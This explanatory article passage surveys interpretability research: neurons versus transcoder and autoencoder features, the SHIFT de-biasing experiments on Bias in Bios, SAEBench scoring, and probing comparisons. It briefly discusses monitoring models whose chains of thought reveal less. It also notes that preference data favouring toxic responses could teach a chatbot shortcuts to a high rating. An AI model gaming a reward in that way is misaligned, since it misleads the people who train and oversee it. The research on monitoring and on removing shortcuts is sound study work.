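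The findings may extend to the cross-layer transcoders used to build Haiku's attribution graphs. In two public cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the connections across layers are not faithful to the model. If they are right, the interventions on Haiku are even more important as evidence relative to the graphs. The comparison with neurons is of little use for judging autoencoders trained on the residual stream, which has no neurons to match.

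### What dictionaries add

Transcoders detect patterns that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and looked for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one. For 76% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero.

A standard accuracy measure would have hidden this difference. The best neurons had an average score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect, at telling texts with the phrase from texts without it. A neuron can be more active on a phrase than on nearly all other text and still be most active on something else. Such a neuron is a good detector in a test where the phrase is common, but a poor representation of the phrase.

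Neurons also seem harder to interpret when researchers consider their whole range of activations. At their highest activations, the neurons of Gemma 3 4B were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but at lower activations they responded to a more mixed set of inputs. For example, three neurons in layer 22 are active when the model translates the Russian word for "red", and each also responds to unrelated things. The transcoder combines two to four neurons into features that respond only to red.

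The model itself may not treat "red" or a two-word phrase as a unit. Sparsity favours features for common combinations even if the model doesn't treat them as units, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model represents such features. Neurons may also do as well as features in larger mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons and use only some of them for each token. In Gemma 4 26B, neurons matched 20% of the phrases.

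### The return to neurons in 2026

Earlier studies may have underrated neurons because of how they measured them. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". They ranked the units by their estimated influence on the choice of verb, kept the top ones, and fixed all the others at their average values. Previous comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes the layer's neurons together. Using the neurons themselves reduced the number of units needed by a factor of about 100, and a better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were then enough to reproduce the model's preferences almost perfectly. This shows that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but it doesn't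 show that each of them has a clear meaning.

Nick Cammarata's October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", makes that further claim. According to IBTimes UK, the essay reports that 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. It attributes many apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and acquires related ones during training. For example, one neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". The first and last patterns have little in common, but "diy" connects them.

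Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of them. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. thezvi points out that the two percentages measure different things, so the increase doesn't directly measure progress. Cammarata calls the language-model audit preliminary.

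Neel Nanda also objects that knowing a neuron's main function doesn't guarantee that we know everything it does. A neuron for pointed objects might do something different when it fires together with another neuron. The audit also needs the same controls as autoencoder features. If people or language models find one main function in many neurons of an untrained Qwen, perhaps because those neurons favour particular tokens, then part of the 90% doesn't reflect what the model learned. Neurons pass the retraining test automatically, since there is no dictionary to retrain.

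Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is weaker than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still mean one thing in a recipe and another in a court ruling, but it may be enough for tracing a single prompt.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much to popularize sparse autoencoders, announced a change in priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and that it now gives more weight to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

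Lindsey attributes the change largely to how newer models behave. They solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their chains of thought reveal less, and investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was representing when it acted. The team is therefore turning to tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. It already uses some of them for monitoring, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

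## Finding and removing the shortcuts a model has learned

A dictionary's features may help people correct a model even if they aren't the model's own units. One possible use is to find and remove learned shortcuts. In the invented hospital classifier, this would mean noticing that the classifier relies on late timestamps and making it stop.

### When removing a cue is the right remedy

Deleting a cue helps only if the model should ignore it altogether. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, contrast a film director's name with the word "not". A model that judges whether a review is positive should ignore the name "Spielberg", because swapping in another director doesn't change the reviewer's opinion. But a model that judges whether two sentences contradict each other needs the "not" in "The differential will not grow" to tell that it contradicts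 "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". The model goes wrong only if it predicts a contradiction whenever it sees "not", whatever the other words are.

Two probabilities capture the difference:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns examples that have both the cue and the label. It is the chance that the correct label changes when we replace the cue with something else that fits.
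- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the cue produces the label.

The director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency. The word "not" has high necessity for a contradiction but low sufficiency. Joshi and colleagues count both cues as spurious because neither is enough to determine the label.

To test whether a model relies on directors' names, researchers can swap the names and check that its answers stay the same. Changing a cue like "not" often changes the correct answer too, so they have to keep the cue and change the rest of the sentence, which brings in new difficulties. For example, models that judge whether one sentence follows from another tend to answer yes when the two share most of their words. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs with many shared words where the correct answer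 was no. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the dataset it had learned from, but on only 56.2% of those in a special test set. That set includes constructions that are rare in the training data, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so the lower score may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

Removing a cue from the model's internal representation works when the cue is irrelevant, but Joshi and colleagues found that it significantly hurts performance when the cue is necessary. Ablating a feature for "not" would presumably hurt performance too. The experiments with autoencoders therefore use cues that the classifier should ignore, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession.

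### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) propose SHIFT, a method in which a person reads through the features a classifier uses and removes the irrelevant ones. They tested it on short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and the labels didn't indicate whether the classifier was supposed to learn gender or profession.

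They first ran the small language model Pythia-70M on each biography and averaged its second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell professors from nurses.

Next they looked for the features that the classifier depends on, using autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They defined a feature's importance as how much ablating it changes the classifier's loss. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature, so they estimated it from the slope of the loss, averaged over ten values between the feature's actual activation and zero. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation lowers the loss by 0.3 on average, removing the feature would raise the loss by about 0.6. They kept the 67 features with an estimated effect above 0.1.

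The researchers then judged each of the 67 features by hand, using the ordinary web text that most activates it and the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is ablated. One feature fires on words about women in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant. They kept another that fires on "nurse" and "RN", the abbreviation for registered nurse. They marked 55 features in all as irrelevant and ablated them. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still ablated.

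The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features ablated | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
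| 55 features ablated, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equally large, we can calculate from the first two columns that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After the ablations, these figures were about 93% and 85%. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although Marks and colleagues never used a biography that separated profession from gender, except for testing.

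The classifier's answers changed a lot, which shows that it used these features. This is the strongest sense of the claim "this feature is X". The choice of features also mattered. Choosing them by the researchers' judgment worked as well overall as choosing 55 features with the help of balanced labels, and it worked better for the worst-off group.

The comparison with neurons is less conclusive. The team found the neurons too hard to interpret to choose among them by hand, and even choosing them with labels gave worse results. But the team also counted entries of the residual stream and of the layers' output vectors as neurons. Arora and colleagues later showed for verb agreement that including such entries makes neurons look much worse than they are.

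*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* raises a more serious objection, that the task is too easy to validate the method. Many of the features in the classifier's circuit detect gendered pronouns or names, and anyone can delete those words without an autoencoder. The critics tried this with a classifier trained directly on the token vectors of a different model, before any layer had processed them. After training on biased biographies with the gendered words removed, it reached 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data.

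Deleting words requires knowing in advance that gender is the problem, whereas someone using SHIFT could discover it by reading the features. The experiment doesn't test this potential advantage, because the researchers built the shortcut into the data and knew what to look for.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography test on three language models with CircuitLasso, a faster method of finding the relevant features. CircuitLasso matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on professions and used fewer features. The same objection applies because the task is the same.

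### Turning the method into a score

Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT for SAEBench. They used four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, with gender as the shortcut. They also used four pairs of product types from Amazon reviews, such as books and CDs, with the reviewer's positive or negative opinion as the shortcut.

In each case, they train a classifier on perfectly biased data, ablate a fixed number of features, usually 20, and measure the accuracy A on balanced data. The score, called spurious correlation removal, is

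S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy before the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended property. If the base accuracy is 0.60, the accuracy after ablation 0.80 and the oracle accuracy 0.95, the score is 0.20 / 0.35, or about 0.57, which means the ablation closed 57% of the gap. A score of 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the ablation made the classifier worse. By the same formula, the 55 ablations by Marks and colleagues would score 0.86, though Marks and colleagues used dictionaries from every layer and removed more features.

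A middling score can occur because the unablated features still carry some information about gender, or because the ablated features also carried information about the profession. A dictionary scores higher when it concentrates the shortcut in a few features that represent little else.

As with absorption, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on Gemma 2 2B at typical sparsity levels, and the original design with an L1 penalty did worst. Most designs got worse as dictionaries grew, but Matryoshka generally improved. Feature splitting may be one reason for the decline. If information about gender is spread evenly over 60 features, ablating 20 of them leaves two thirds of it in place. Absorption could have a similar effect, since a feature for a particular first name might also carry part of the gender direction.

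Karvonen and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do worse only because ablating 20 features removes a smaller fraction of them. The decline persisted when they ablated between 5 and 500 features. Their more detailed results show that the L1 design also improves with size, though from a very low level, whereas their main text describes only Matryoshka as an exception to the decline. Matryoshka's advantage disappeared in the smaller model Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that small models may represent professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work well.

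Brzozowski and Chung found that aligned training, which ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder direction, raised the score at every sparsity level they tested in Pythia-160M, but in Gemma 2 2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) report in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that combining several dictionaries removes spurious correlations better than using one. This fits the finding that separately trained dictionaries contain different features, so one may isolate a shortcut that another mixes with something else.

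Karvonen and colleagues automate SHIFT by replacing the step that made it interesting, in which a person reads the features. They train a second classifier to predict the shortcut, such as gender, and ablate the features that contribute most to its output. They report that features chosen this way match the intended concepts, according to both human and automated checks, and the procedure avoids the cost and possible bias of using a language model as the judge. But it needs gender labels, and it needs biographies that break the biased set's pairing of gender with profession, because within that set a gender classifier and a profession classifier would learn from identical labels. Anyone with such data could train the profession classifier on it instead. The score therefore measures how cleanly a dictionary isolates a known shortcut, but not whether the dictionary would help anyone find an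 unknown one.

### Known properties and simpler methods

A broader test is whether features help detect a given property in a model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a tweet expresses happiness. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the yes and no examples. They compared this with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied directly to the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

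The comparison simulates someone who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With the autoencoder classifiers among the options, this person would have chosen them for 14 of the 113 tasks. Average performance on new test data would have been slightly worse than if they had not been an option.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did not meaningfully improve classifiers on average when the team reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, or gave some of the examples wrong labels. They had expected features to help most in these difficult conditions. With few training examples, for instance, a ready-made list of meaningful features might keep a classifier from fitting noise.

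When the test texts were of a different kind from the training texts, the autoencoder classifiers often did worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best feature scored 0.99 on English sentences, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad, but this was visible only in tests on another language.

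Shortcuts among the chosen features explain little of the failure. The team had OpenAI's o1 model rank eight features per task by relevance and dropped the lower-ranked ones. On two of the three tasks they tried, this raised the score on the new kind of text by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the classifiers had lost.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for features on a single dataset, using activations from every token rather than only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used every token, the share of datasets on which autoencoders did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% after they gave the competing method a better way of combining tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing autoencoders with a weak competing method.

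In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training data. Linear probes, which take little compute to train, did better than autoencoders. Partly because of this, the team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders. The two negative results aren't fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both studies, but the tasks were different.

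### Patterns nobody thought to look for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they all concern the wrong use of autoencoders, which is detecting a concept the user already has in mind. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding out which concepts matter, because a dictionary supplies a long list of candidates that nobody had to think of beforehand.

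One proposed explanation for the negative results is that the encoder computes its features from the activation, so the features can't contain information that the activation lacks. This explains why a classifier with plenty of data gains nothing from them, but not why they also fail to help when there are only a few examples, where a good set of features could still have made learning easier.

Their argument about discovery is stronger. A feature with gaps keeps making mistakes when used as a detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis that researchers can test without it. Suppose a feature predicts which news headlines get the most clicks and seems to respond to surprise. Researchers can label the headlines for surprise by other means and check whether surprising ones get more clicks. If the feature's label is wrong, they lose some time but aren't permanently misled.

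Peng and colleagues cite a study led by Movva that used this approach on headlines and US congressional speeches. The approach produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or counting phrases. In another study, Movva's team looked for features that predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer, in the kind of data companies use to train chatbots. In some of the data, people tended to prefer toxic responses and disfavor responses that emphasized environmental sustainability. A model trained on such data could learn these preferences as shortcuts to a high rating.

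Kantamneni and colleagues found a simpler shortcut in one of their own datasets, for telling human text from ChatGPT text. A single feature ranked a random ChatGPT text above a random human one 82% of the time, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which seemed unrelated to the task. They then found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. A classifier given only the last token could therefore do well without learning anything about either writer's style. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the full stop is an irrelevant cue, because adding or deleting it doesn't change who wrote the text.

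The team found another problem in CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, and in many of the cases where it conflicted with the official label, the researchers sided with the feature. They had three language models judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the official label on 25% of them. On these disputed sentences, the single feature matched the majority more often than logistic regression did. This may be because the regression, unlike the dictionary, was trained on the faulty labels.

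Simpler methods could have led to both discoveries. When the team ran the logistic regression for the ChatGPT task on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. The regression for CoLA flagged mislabelled sentences too. However, the researchers tried this only after they had learned from the features what to look for. They also note that, in principle, a dictionary can list separately the cues that a regression may blend into one direction. Tools such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions for many of the features.

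It is thus still uncertain whether autoencoders are better at discovery. A contributor to the discussion of *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* agrees that the probing results matter little to someone who wants only to discover features, but considers autoencoders much less useful if that is all they can do. A fair test would ask two groups to name a shortcut they had not been told about. One group could read a classifier's features, as in SHIFT, and the other could read the texts on which a logistic regression is most active. A feature that predicts the labels shows only that the cue is in the data, so the researchers could confirm an answer by editing the cue in new texts and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes.
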